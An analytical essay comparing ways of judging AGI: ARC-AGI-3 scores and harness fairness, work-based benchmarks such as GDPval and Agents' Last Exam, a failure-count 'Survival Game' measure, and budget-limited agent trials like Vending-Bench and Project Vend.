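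### From under 1% to nearly 100%

The best models improved greatly within six months. The table gives the main results, with a separate column for runs that used the developer's own software settings. OpenAI measured the 38.3% score itself, and ARC Prize measured the 99.9% score.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Developer's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.5% | – |
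| July | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also compares the model's moves with people's. In a run that scored 98.6% with OpenAI's settings, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. That margin is wide enough that Astra's lead probably wasn't due to the more lenient baseline. By this measure, Astra learned the games more efficiently than the people who had finished them.

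Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. It described each game in its own shorthand, recording where the objects were, what each control did and which moves had to come next. The leading models tended either to miss how a game worked or to understand it and then play about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI models to keep needing far more exploration than people, even after the models began to solve the games.

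Other developers' models have since reached similar scores. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, all from November 2026. It has no entry for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These scores are comparable with Astra's 99.9% only if the models could also keep their reasoning between moves.

Weaker models are still far behind. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Being good at the puzzles evidently doesn't make a model good at the games, which suggests that the games do measure a separate ability.

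### Which harness is fair

Astra scored 37 points lower in the Standard harness than in the one ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness discards the model's reasoning after every move, so the model can carry forward only the notes it writes in its reply. The Provider Adapter keeps the reasoning and summarises the older parts of a long session instead of cutting them off (compaction).

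The dispute about this began in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. Sol finished all six levels with the same two features switched on. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet responded by ruling out any harness that is built for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that every customer can use, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. When Astra arrived, ARC Prize published results from both harnesses.

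Chollet had good reason to distrust special-purpose harnesses. Researchers at Duke University had built one while working with a few of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the model scored zero on another game with or without the harness. Much of the intelligence behind the 97.1% presumably came from the researchers rather than the model.

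Some critics object to the Provider Adapter on similar grounds. The Next Web titled its article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports complaints that the adapter is proprietary and that rival developers can't use it. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that it treats every company's model alike, and that a future AGI should be able to solve the games using only its own notes. People in the trials had no notepad, so a model that can write notes might even seem to have an advantage.

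But those people could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. A model in the Standard harness loses its train of thought after each move and keeps only a written message, and none of the participants played under that condition. The two features also contain no knowledge of the games, and Astra had to work out the rules in both harnesses, so The Next Web's title exaggerates.

Astra's results at different settings support the same conclusion. ARC Prize ran it at six levels of reasoning effort. In the Standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, and it did better at "none" than at "low". With the Provider Adapter, all six runs scored between 96.7% and 99.9%. Astra could evidently learn the games at any setting, and its Standard score depended heavily on how well its notes preserved what it had learned. Taking good notes is a useful skill, but people didn't need it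 to play these games.

The Provider Adapter is therefore the fairer comparison with a person, but that doesn't make every tool acceptable. In a third harness, called PRO-LONG, Astra could also write and run programs, and it built a maze solver and a simulator for the moving patrols. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human participants could not run code.

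Live Science also reports that an early draft of OpenAI's launch material gave Astra's score as 98.6%, but the published version gave 99.9%. Two Stanford researchers cited shifting figures like this one as a sign that companies rerun tests with small changes until they get the best number. Both scores appear in ARC Prize's table, for two levels of reasoning effort. Choosing the best of the six runs did make Astra look better, but that run scored little more than three points above the worst.

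### Efficient in moves, expensive in money

Whether Astra learns "as efficiently as a human" depends on what one counts. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for the set of 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human participants roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses, mostly for their time. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a brain uses costs less than a tenth of a cent per game.

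Measured by moves, Astra is about twice as efficient as a typical successful player, but measured by money it is about 27 times less efficient. Falling prices could close the cost gap without any change in how the model learns, which is a good reason to keep cost out of a definition of intelligence. Prior experience is harder to leave out because it was central to Chollet's original argument. A model's experience comes from its training data, while people have spent years handling objects and, in many cases, playing video games. Nobody has a convincing way to compare the two, so the claim that Astra learns more efficiently than people holds only for learning after the game begins.

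### Whether the test can ever be passed for good

When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it repeated this when Astra came close to one. The games are closed, with fixed rules and a definite way to win, and deterministic, so the same move in the same situation always has the same result. Someone who starts a business or looks after a sick relative can't rely on either. The games also contain no language or other people, and a successful attempt typically takes a person about eight minutes. A model could therefore finish all of them and still, like GPT-5, retain nothing from one session to the next.

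The ARC Prize Foundation was less cautious when scores were low. In *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, it described novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation as demands of both the games and real-world tasks. If the demands are the same, a near-perfect score should count for more than the foundation now allows.

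These statements are consistent if learning the games is necessary for AGI but not sufficient. A model that can't learn a game most people find manageable has failed to match people, but learning all 135 would cover only a small sample of what people can learn. The foundation's definition requires a system to be able to acquire *any* human skill, which no finite set of tasks can confirm. Since September, the foundation has had to find other evidence that AGI has not arrived.

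According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, the ARC-AGI series exists to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level AGI, so each new version has to look for whatever gap is left. A sceptic might object that a criterion can never be met if its owners renew it whenever a model meets it. Chollet and his colleagues accept that the target moves, but the definition of AGI stays the same while the search for counterexamples continues.

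This reply works only if designers could try hard to invent tasks that untrained people learn easily and leading models don't, and fail. That is possible in principle, but the foundation has set no limit on how long they should try, so its approach lacks the kind of threshold that the ability batteries have. The foundation could set one in advance, for example by inviting several independent teams to spend a year looking for such a task and agreeing on what to conclude if none of them found one.

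ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years and ARC-AGI-2 well over one, whereas ARC-AGI-3 lasted a little over five months. This trend is some evidence that new gaps between people and AI are getting harder to find or easier to close, although part of it may reflect how much developers now spend on closing them.

The foundation is considering how its next benchmark could test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Few of the people who came to the test centre in San Francisco could have done either. A model might therefore fail the new benchmark even if it could learn everything an ordinary person can. The benchmark would then measure how far the model is from exceptional inventors and researchers, rather than from people in general.

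## The case for judging by paid work and economic effect

Some researchers and companies think an *economic criterion* should decide whether an AI system is AGI. This means judging the system by the paid work it can do, the money it makes or its effect on the economy. Employers judge people in a similar way. A person may show ability by learning an unfamiliar game quickly, but an employer would still want to know whether they can do the job.

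One argument for judging AGI by paid work is that such work is extremely varied. A receptionist calms an angry visitor, a programmer traces a fault through somebody else's code, and a bank examiner notices what is missing from a set of accounts. Nobody chose these activities to fit a theory of intelligence, whereas the designers of a set of ability tests have to decide which abilities to include and may overlook some. A system that did most of the jobs in an economy would have to remember last week's instructions and pick up the habits of a new workplace, whether or not the test designers had listed those abilities.

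The person paying for the work also has a reason to check it. A client who learns from the tax office that a return was wrong can find another accountant. Clients sometimes pay for worthless advice, but they judge the work themselves instead of relying on an AI developer or a test designer.

Work is also harder to prepare for than an exam, because next month's clients will bring documents that don't exist yet and change their minds halfway through the job. Where preparation does help, it matters less than it would in an exam, because clients need the skill however it was acquired. Chollet discounts a skill that took an enormous amount of practice, but an accountant's knowledge of tax law is just as useful to a client if it took years to learn.

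In a contribution published by the OECD, the computer scientist Ernest Davis argues that tests made for people can mislead when an AI system takes them, and that human-level results may be irrelevant to how useful the system will be. This is a further reason to look at work directly.

### From one job to the world economy

In 2005, Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed an "employment test" that would measure progress by the share of human jobs machines could do acceptably. His lecture slides listed jobs including convention planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's essay *What is AGI?* (2013) describes this test as even more demanding than Goertzel's, in which a robot enrols at a university, takes classes as people do and earns a degree. That seems right, since a degree prepares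 its holder for only a few of the jobs on Nilsson's list.

The employment test gives a score but doesn't set a threshold for AGI. Machines could also score highly without any of them being general, for example if a thousand companies each wrote a program for a different job. Anyone who uses the test to identify AGI therefore has to require that a single system can do all the jobs, or can learn each of them with about as much training as a new employee gets.

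Under OpenAI's charter, AGI has to be highly autonomous and do most economically valuable work better than people. Sarma and colleagues use a similar definition but ask only for work at or above human level, and they emphasise performance on tasks over the autonomous pursuit of goals. A system that writes excellent legal briefs might count toward AGI under their definition even if a lawyer had to assign and check each one, but it would have trouble meeting the charter's requirement of autonomy.

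Surveys of AI researchers ask about *high-level machine intelligence*, which exists when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Requiring "every" task avoids the argument over what counts as "most", but makes the standard much harder to meet. Requiring machines to be cheaper also makes it harder. Astra beat people at the ARC-AGI-3 games but cost far more per game, which alone would have made it fail this standard.

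The 2023 survey, whose median date was 2047, also gave a 10% chance of reaching this standard by 2027, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*. The previous survey's median was 13 years later. Sarma and colleagues note that different wordings of the same definition can move the answers by 10 to 15 years. The survey asked respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both this milestone and its other one, full automation of labour, although Sarma and colleagues describe the latter as requiring deployment. Slow adoption by employers therefore can't explain why the two dates are so far apart.

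One proposal would count AGI as reached when AI could automate over 90% of the economic roles that existed in 2025. This threshold is stricter than "most" but allows exceptions, such as jobs where customers insist on a person.

AGI can also be judged by its effect on the whole economy. "Transformative AI" usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Some forecasters define a growth threshold for this, commonly a rise in world output of about 30% a year, roughly ten times the recent rate. Output would then double in under three years, compared with about 23 years at 3% growth.

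A growth threshold avoids the need to list jobs, because economic statistics already include the output of most of them. But the evidence arrives late, and it can't show whether one general system or thousands of narrow ones caused the growth. Company-level thresholds, such as the $100 billion in profits in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft or Suleyman's $1 million challenge, are easier to observe, but a company can increase its profits by taking customers from a rival, without adding anything to the economy.

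### What "most" depends on

Suppose an economy has 100 workers. Fifty are cleaners earning $40,000 a year each, 30 are bookkeepers earning $80,000, and 20 are lawyers earning $200,000. Together they earn $8.4 million a year. The table shows how much of this economy a system covers under three ways of counting.

| What the system can do | Kinds of job | Workers | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | 1 of 3 | 50% | 24% |
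| Bookkeeping and law | 2 of 3 | 50% | 76% |
| Law only | 1 of 3 | 20% | 48% |

A robot that cleans and a program that does bookkeeping and law can each do the jobs of half the workers, so neither does most of the work if every worker counts equally. If work is weighted by pay, the program easily does most of it and the robot falls far short. The charter's phrase "economically valuable" suggests weighting by pay. Nilsson's "share of jobs" could mean a share of the kinds of job or of individual positions, and these also give different results in this example.

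A benchmark can also be scored by either the number of tasks completed or the money earned. *DAYJOB* (2026) describes SWE-Lancer, an earlier benchmark that values each freelance programming task at what the client paid. An agent that solves ten $50 tasks and fails one worth $5,000 has completed 91% of the tasks but earned 9% of the available money.

Pay is an imperfect measure of value because it also reflects scarcity and bargaining power. If a licensing rule keeps lawyers' fees high, repealing it will lower the program's score without changing what the program can do.

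Automation causes a similar problem, because work usually gets cheaper once machines do it. Suppose the program takes over all the bookkeeping and law for a tenth of the old price, and clients want the same amount of both. Spending on those services falls from $6.4 million to $640,000, while the cleaners still earn $2 million. Bookkeeping and law therefore fall from 76% of total spending to 24%, although the amount of work hasn't changed. Someone who looked only at current spending would conclude that AI does just about a quarter of the valuable work.

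An evaluator can avoid this by fixing the list of jobs, and what they paid, at a particular date, which is the reason for specifying the roles *of 2025*. The date has to be fairly recent. Most people in 1800 worked on the land, and machinery now does most of what they did, so tractors and combine harvesters would meet much of a standard based on the jobs of 1800. A fixed list also goes out of date. If people move into new occupations, a system might do 90% of the jobs of 2025 but hardly any of the jobs people have by then.

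### Tests built from professional work

No evaluator can try a system in every job, so researchers use samples of professional work instead. The table compares four of them.

| Test | Material | How evaluators judge it | Human comparison | Recent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations | Experts choose between two pieces of work | A professional's version of the same task | 70.9% (GPT-5.2, December 2025) |
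| Remote Labor Index | About 250 freelance projects | Experts decide whether a client would accept the work | The freelancer's finished project | 2.5% (best agent at launch, 2025) |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | 122 public tasks from 55 fields | Mostly automatic checks against a hidden answer | No human score | 47.5% fully completed (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |
| AutomationBench | Multi-step workflows | Not described in OpenAI's announcement | No human score given | 41.4% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

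OpenAI created GDPval from work in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. A model and a professional produce the same item, such as a report or spreadsheet, and experts compare the two without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reports scores of 38.8% for GPT-5 and 70.9% for GPT-5.2. OpenAI called GPT-5.2 the first model to perform at or above expert level on well-specified tasks, and claimed that it worked more than 11 times as fast as the experts for less than 1% of the cost.

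Counting ties as successes inflates the score. If two equally good professionals tied in 20% of comparisons, each would win or tie 60% of the time, so a model would need about 60%, not 50%, to match them. GPT-5.2 scored above 60%, but an evaluator needs to know how often ties occur before concluding from the score that a model outperforms professionals.

OpenAI has since moved to an internal successor, GDPval v2, based on longer projects in fields such as consulting, finance and design. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. This gain shows progress, but not how close either model is to the level of a professional.

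The Remote Labor Index uses projects that clients had already bought from freelancers. An agent gets the client's instructions and files, and experts decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work in place of the freelancer's. The "automation rate" is the share of projects that the agent completes to that standard. *DAYJOB*, published in October 2026, still cites the 2.5% rate from the benchmark's launch, which is too old to describe the models of late 2026.

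The largest of these collections is *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026). More than 250 professionals helped to build it, many by submitting projects that had taken them days or weeks. The agent works on a remote computer with the software that specialists use. In one task it simulates molten plastic filling a mould, and in another it extracts the figures from a company's annual report. A program then compares its output with a reference file that the agent can't see. Many tasks also have a condition that the agent must meet before it gets any credit. For example, a design for cutting a metal part scores zero if the cutting tool would collide with something. Evaluators use an AI judge only when they can't check the result exactly, and they ask it narrow yes-or-no questions.

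Sun and colleagues report both a score, which gives partial credit, and a pass rate, which counts only the tasks an agent fully completed. The 59.3% for Agents' Last Exam in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* is the score. On the leaderboard for the exam's first version, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, Astra's pass rate is 34.2%, and the highest is 38.2%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

These results are much better than those Sun and colleagues published in June 2026, when the best agent completed 24% of the tasks. The average pass rate on the hardest group of tasks was below 1% then, and Claude Opus 5.5 has since reached 15.8% on that group.

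The current version has different tasks, so its results aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* reports that Astra completes 42.6% of the new set and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, completes 47.5%. OpenAI advertised a 5.5-point lead for GPT-6.2 Astra over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) explains that this lead was in partial-credit scores. It also reports that Fable's result covered only 113 of the 122 tasks, because the leaderboard left out nine that used a fallback model. Counting only fully completed tasks, Fable scores 46.9%, less than a point behind.

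Nobody has published a pass rate for people to compare with the 47.5%, so the test can rank AI systems but can't show how far they are from human level. Professionals finished the original projects, but another professional in the same field might fail some of the automatic checks, particularly within the five hours that Sun and colleagues allowed the agents.

AutomationBench has the same limitation. In OpenAI's launch table, Astra scores 41.4%, compared with 18.1% for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 31.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The gains are impressive if the measurements are sound, but the announcement doesn't describe the tasks, so readers can't tell from it whether 41.4% represents two-fifths of an office job or something much narrower.

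### Why models look close to professionals on one test and far behind on another

In 2025, GPT-5 won or tied nearly four in ten GDPval comparisons, while the best agent on the Remote Labor Index completed one project in forty. Because both results come from the same year, most of this difference must come from the tests rather than from advances in the models.

One reason is the size of the work. A GDPval task is self-contained and comes with the necessary files and instructions, so someone has already turned a vague need into a clear assignment. The experts who graded the 220 public tasks rated 89% of them as well specified. A freelance project can have many parts that all have to be right and fit together, so an agent that gets most parts right can still fail most projects. If a project has ten parts and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it finishes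 only 35% of such projects without an error. At 70% per part, it finishes about 3%.

The two tests also differ in that GDPval judges choose the better of two pieces of work, while Remote Labor Index judges decide whether a client would accept one. Suppose an AI system draws an attractive floor plan but leaves out the bathroom door. A grader might prefer it to a dull but correct plan because it is clearer, but the client can't build from it. Acceptance can also be the easier standard to meet. The owner of a small café may be content with a menu design that any expert would rank below a professional's, and Nilsson asked only for acceptable work.

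Agents' Last Exam shows how much the scoring rule matters by scoring the same work both with partial credit and by full completion. On the easiest group of tasks in the first version, Astra scored 82.3% with partial credit but completed 52.2% of the tasks. On the hardest group, the figures were 27.4% and 10.5%. The completion rate is the relevant figure for a client who needs a finished product, but an employer who has someone to repair unfinished work may get considerable value from partial results.

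A model's score also depends on which occupations the test samples. Sun and colleagues divide computer-based work into 55 fields, and estimate that GDPval covers 16 of them and the Remote Labor Index 14. Performance varies widely between fields. Two leading models scored roughly 55% to 85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and the environment, but below 25% in education. A test with more mathematics and less education would have made the same models look much more capable.

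Some failures may also stem more from unfamiliarity with tools and trades than from poor reasoning. Sun and colleagues examined the tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 failed. In about three-quarters of the failures, the model misunderstood the task or chose a poor approach, which they attribute to missing specialist knowledge. Graphical software was meant to be the main tool in 34% of the public tasks, but agents often wrote their own scripts instead. Developers can correct such gaps with training, and OpenAI says it trained Astra specifically for professional environments.

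That training weakens the claim that work is hard to prepare for. Work for live clients still is, but developers can prepare for a fixed set of tasks as they would for an exam, even if every task came from a real office. Sun and colleagues keep about 90% of their tasks private and plan to replace the public ones regularly, which makes memorising answers less useful. But they hope the benchmark will lead developers to improve their systems for neglected industries, so they don't want to discourage all preparation. This is reasonable economically, because an agent that has learned mould design can do that work. However, its score is then weaker evidence of how it would cope in an industry that no benchmark covers.

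### Physical and unpaid work

These tests leave out physical work. Sun and colleagues deliberately exclude industries whose main work isn't digital, and freelance projects delivered online are digital too. Half the workers in the toy economy are cleaners, so even a perfect score on such a test would leave half the workforce's jobs untested.

The usual reply is that this is a limit of the tests, not of the criterion. Nilsson's list includes a housekeeping cleaner, and the charter's phrase "economically valuable work" does not exclude physical work. Someone who cares only about mental ability can restrict the criterion to work that people do at a computer. Either choice is defensible, but it has to be explicit. A company that tests its model only on office work and announces that the model does "most economically valuable work" has narrowed its own definition.

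Another difficulty is that a criterion based on wages could ignore a great deal of skilled unpaid work, including housework, care for elderly relatives and volunteering. A woman's childcare counts toward the economy when a neighbour pays her for it, but not when she does much the same things for her own children.

Much unpaid work has a market price somewhere. An evaluator can value an hour of home childcare at what a nanny would charge, and an hour of cooking at a cook's wage, as economists do when they estimate the value of housework. With those hours added, the criterion covers a much larger part of what people do. Some activities can't be valued this way because it matters who does them. A paid visitor can read to someone's grandmother, but can't replace a visit from her grandchild. However, these activities are poor tests for AGI, since another human would fail them too.

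*JobBench* (2026) makes the more basic objection that selecting tasks by their economic value encourages developers to replace people. Its 130 tasks, drawn from 35 occupations, are instead ones that workers say they would most like to hand over. This is a sensible way to decide which products to build but would make a poor test for AGI, because people may prefer to hand over the tedious parts of their jobs and keep the difficult ones. A system that could do only the tedious parts would assist workers but not replace them.

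### Why a sample of tasks is not a job

Jobs include work that nobody assigns. An office manager might notice that a new supplier's invoices look odd, remember that the finance director dislikes surprises, and decide whom to tell first. A test that begins with written instructions leaves this work out. OpenAI claimed expert-level performance for GPT-5.2 only on well-specified tasks. This restriction matters because much of a professional's skill is finding out what a client needs.

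Defenders of work-based tests can respond by making the samples more like jobs. The projects in Agents' Last Exam already represent days or weeks of professional work, although each still has a defined end. Evaluators could go further and give the system a trial period, as employers do with new staff. For three months, the system would answer to a manager, receive vague and conflicting requests, and be responsible for its mistakes. The trial would be slow and expensive, and few firms would risk important work on it, but it would directly test what the samples omit.

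Even a perfect record of which tasks a system can do wouldn't settle how many jobs it can do. Suppose 20 accountants each spend 95% of their time on tasks the system can handle and 5% on client meetings, which it can't. By Nilsson's measure, the system can't do any of these jobs. But the firm could give all the meetings to one accountant and dismiss the other 19. If it kept everyone and found more clients, it could serve up to 20 times as many people.

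Davis makes the related point that a new technology often transforms the whole process instead of doing what people did before. A firm with a capable AI system might stop producing monthly reports because managers can ask the system for any figure at any time. The system would make the report-writer's job unnecessary without ever doing it, and a strict comparison between the system and the report-writer would miss this effect.

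Checking the results also takes time, which the benchmarks don't count. Astra's run on the first version of Agents' Last Exam cost an estimated $1,100 for 147 tasks, or about $22 for each one it fully completed. That is very little for work based on projects that took professionals days or weeks. But about two-thirds of the results were incomplete or wrong, and an ordinary office has no reference file to show which ones. The firm could save a lot if a specialist can check each result in ten minutes, but it saves nothing if checking takes as long as doing the work.

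A measure closer to the economic criterion would therefore count the hours of human work, including checking and repairs, that a firm still needs to produce the same output at the same quality. In the accounting example, those hours would fall by up to 95%, even though the system can't do any accountant's whole job. An evaluator could measure the change in a trial with two similar teams, only one of which uses the system.

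## The case for judging by survival on limited resources

Some researchers think intelligence is above all the ability to cope with problems when resources are limited, and that a test for AGI should put systems in that situation. For example, if a supplier disappears or the wrong stock arrives, the owner of a small shop has to find a way around the problem before the money runs out. A salaried accountant is more protected, because they can ask a manager for help and are paid whether or not this month's clients were happy.

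The computer scientist Pei Wang has long defended a similar definition, that intelligence is a system's ability to adapt to its environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. A system works under these conditions when its memory and computing power are limited, it has to respond in time, and it may face problems that nobody prepared it for. By this definition, a doctor who has to treat a patient before the test results come back shows intelligence, but a program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible game doesn't, however well it plays, because it has all the knowledge and time it needs.

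A *survival criterion* gives a system limited attempts or money in an open environment. Its main attraction is that mistakes accumulate. In a set of professional tasks, failing one doesn't affect the next, but a shop that spends its budget on candles nobody wants has less to spend on everything else. As with paid work, the system can also fail through a weakness that no test designer thought of. Reliability matters more than average performance, because one very bad month can wipe out the gains from five good ones.

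### Counting failures before the first success

*Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error* (Zhan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure this, called the Survival Game. The members of an imagined species queue outside a room and go in one at a time to answer a question. Anyone who answers wrongly dies, and the next one goes in. The species survives if someone answers correctly before the queue runs out, and the fewer members die first, the more intelligent the species is at that question.

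For an AI system, the corresponding measure is X, the number of failed attempts before the first success. Evaluators measure it on many versions of the same task. Zhan and colleagues focus mainly on how often X is very large. If an assistant usually succeeds on the second attempt but occasionally needs a million, its owner can't leave it unsupervised, because the owner can't predict which tasks will take that many.

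They describe the large values of X with a *power law*:

P(X = x) = C × x^(−α)

Here P(X = x) is the probability of exactly x failures, and C is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Long runs of failure are rarer when α is larger. The system's level depends on whether X has a finite average and a finite variance, which measures how widely X spreads around its average.

We can sort the failure counts into bands: 1 to 10, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 and so on. If α is 1.7, each band is about one-fifth as likely as the one before it, but the numbers in it are ten times as large. Each band therefore adds about twice as much to the average as the previous one, and the average grows without limit. If α is 2.5, each band is about one thirty-second as likely as the last, so the additions shrink and the average is finite. The variance still grows without limit because it depends on the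 squares of the failure counts, which are a hundred times larger in each new band. If α is 3.5, each band is only about one three-hundredth as likely as the last, and the average and the variance are both finite.

Zhan and colleagues call a system Limited if α is at most 2, Capable if α is above 2 and at most 3, and Autonomous if α is above 3. The table shows what the three examples imply when a task allows at most 1,000 failures and when it allows at most a million. It counts only the cases a system gets wrong at first. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance.

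| α | Level | Average failures (limit 1,000) | Average failures (limit 1 million) | Standard deviation (limit 1,000) | Standard deviation (limit 1 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | Limited | 12 | 101 | 53 | 4,860 |
| 2.5 | Capable | 1.9 | 1.9 | 6.5 | 39 |
| 3.5 | Autonomous | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

On average, the Capable system does almost as well as the Autonomous one, but its worst cases get much worse as the number of possible wrong answers grows. With no limit on failures, the Limited system would fail more than 100 times in about 1 in 36 cases, the Capable system in 1 in 2,000, and the Autonomous system in 1 in 285,000.

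No real task has infinitely many wrong answers, so Zhan and colleagues treat the number of failures as infinite when it approaches the number of attempts needed to try every possibility, as with a monkey that types at random until it produces the works of Shakespeare.

Zhan and colleagues argue that an AGI should reach the Autonomous Level on at least every basic human task. They count it as an advantage that this standard involves no comparison with people, since a test tied to human performance is no longer useful once machines surpass it. They also object that most other tests depend on somebody's choice of tasks and threshold, but their own standard requires somebody to decide which human tasks are basic. They accept, too, that people may not be at the Autonomous Level on every task, in which case an AGI would have to be more reliable than the people it is supposed to match.

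### The results of early 2025

The Survival Game distinguished well between simple programs for recognizing handwritten digits. A linear classifier, which treats a picture as one long list of pixel values, reached the Limited Level. A small neural network given the same list reached the Capable Level. A convolutional network, which looks for local patterns such as strokes and curves, came close to the Autonomous Level. Zhan and colleagues conclude that a system reaches a higher level when its design better fits the structure of the task.

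Harder tasks gave much worse results. Every model tested was at the Limited Level at naming the object in a photograph. Every model was also at that level at finding the photograph that matched a written description, with α around 1.7 or lower. Recommendation systems, which guess what a shopper or film viewer will like next, did even worse, with α below 1.

The language models had up to about 72 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. They came closest to the Capable Level when writing beginner-level computer programs. They were at the Limited Level in general writing in all nine languages tested, and even in reproducing French and Chinese laws, which mostly takes memory. Larger models did better, but the gains shrank as the models grew.

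From this trend, Zhan and colleagues projected that a model would need 10²⁶ parameters to reach the Autonomous Level on general language tasks. That is about 100,000 times the number of neurons in all human brains combined. The chips needed just to hold such a model would cost 40 million times Apple's market value. Even if hardware kept improving at its historical pace, it would take 70 years before it could support a model of that size.

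### What the failure counts measure

These results are less damning than they look, because none of the models made repeated attempts. A model gives every possible answer a score, and Zhan and colleagues ranked the answers from the highest score to the lowest. If the correct answer came 41st, they counted 40 failures. A programmer whose code crashes reads the error message and changes the next attempt, whereas this ranking is fixed before the first failure. The experiments therefore leave out adaptation, which is central to Wang's definition.

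Another problem is that the writing tests treat only the human author's next word as correct. Zhan and colleagues counted every word that a model ranked above it as a failure. If the author wrote "The shop opened at dawn" and the model preferred "nine", the model's sentence would be just as good, but "dawn" might be 300th on its list, which would count as 299 failures. Zhan and colleagues recognise that this method overestimates failures, but they argue that α is still correct if the failures before *any* good answer are proportional to the failures before the author's answer. They say that they haven't verified this assumption. In the example, there are no failures before a good answer and 299 before the author's. If unusual but harmless word choices by human authors cause many of the long runs of failure, α is too low and the models are more reliable than their level suggests.

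The levels also mean little when there are few possible answers. A system that reads a digit or answers the ten-option multiple-choice questions in another of the tests can be wrong at most nine times. Yet models had an α below 1 on those multiple-choice questions, which puts them in the category of systems whose expected number of guesses is infinite.

Zhan and colleagues also conclude that the models can "hardly perform basic addition and subtraction", although the same models did relatively well on competition mathematics. The difference probably comes from the format. In the primary-school problems, a model had to give the numerical answer directly, with no space for working. In the competition problems, it predicted a written solution one word at a time and could see all the correct words up to that point. A person would also find it easier to continue a half-finished proof than to do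 a long sum without paper.

The projection is the weakest part of the case. The language models ranged from about half a billion to 72 billion parameters, a factor of roughly 150, but the projected model is more than a thousand trillion times larger than the largest of them. A small error in the slope of the trend would therefore change the answer by many orders of magnitude. The projection also assumes that developers improve models only by enlarging them. Size alone had already proved a poor guide to performance on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, where the breakthrough came from step-by-step reasoning. The figure of 10²⁶ parameters describes where one method of early 2025 seemed to lead and does not estimate how far the models of late 2026 are from AGI.

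The basic idea is still sound despite these problems. Whether a system can work unsupervised depends on its worst runs of failure, which an average doesn't show. To measure this properly, evaluators would need to let agents make real attempts, see the consequences and try again.

### Agents with a budget

Businesses offer a natural way to do that, because their bank balance limits how much they can fail. Suleyman's test gives an AI $100,000 and a few months to make $1 million on an online retail platform. The AI would have to find a product that people want, get somebody to manufacture it, and sell it at a profit. Hardly any human merchants multiply their money by ten in a few months, so an AI could run a good business and still fail the test. Zhan and colleagues rightly object that the $1 million threshold is arbitrary, since an AI that makes $900,000 has shown almost the same ability.

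Andon Labs, a startup that Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund founded in 2023, has worked on more modest versions. Its benchmark Vending-Bench simulates a vending machine business. An agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, and has to order stock, set prices and collect the cash without human help. The run ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. In the first results, from early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with about $840 for the one person who tried, but it ended its worst run with less than the initial $500. Every model had runs in which it misread delivery dates, forgot orders or got stuck on something irrelevant, and it seldom recovered.

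In mid-2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same thing with a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, in an experiment called Project Vend. Claudius, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude, chose the stock and set the prices, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves. By Anthropic's account, the shop lost money in its first weeks. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than they cost, told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and passed up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15. It also gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Petersson later claimed that the business was running well within six months.

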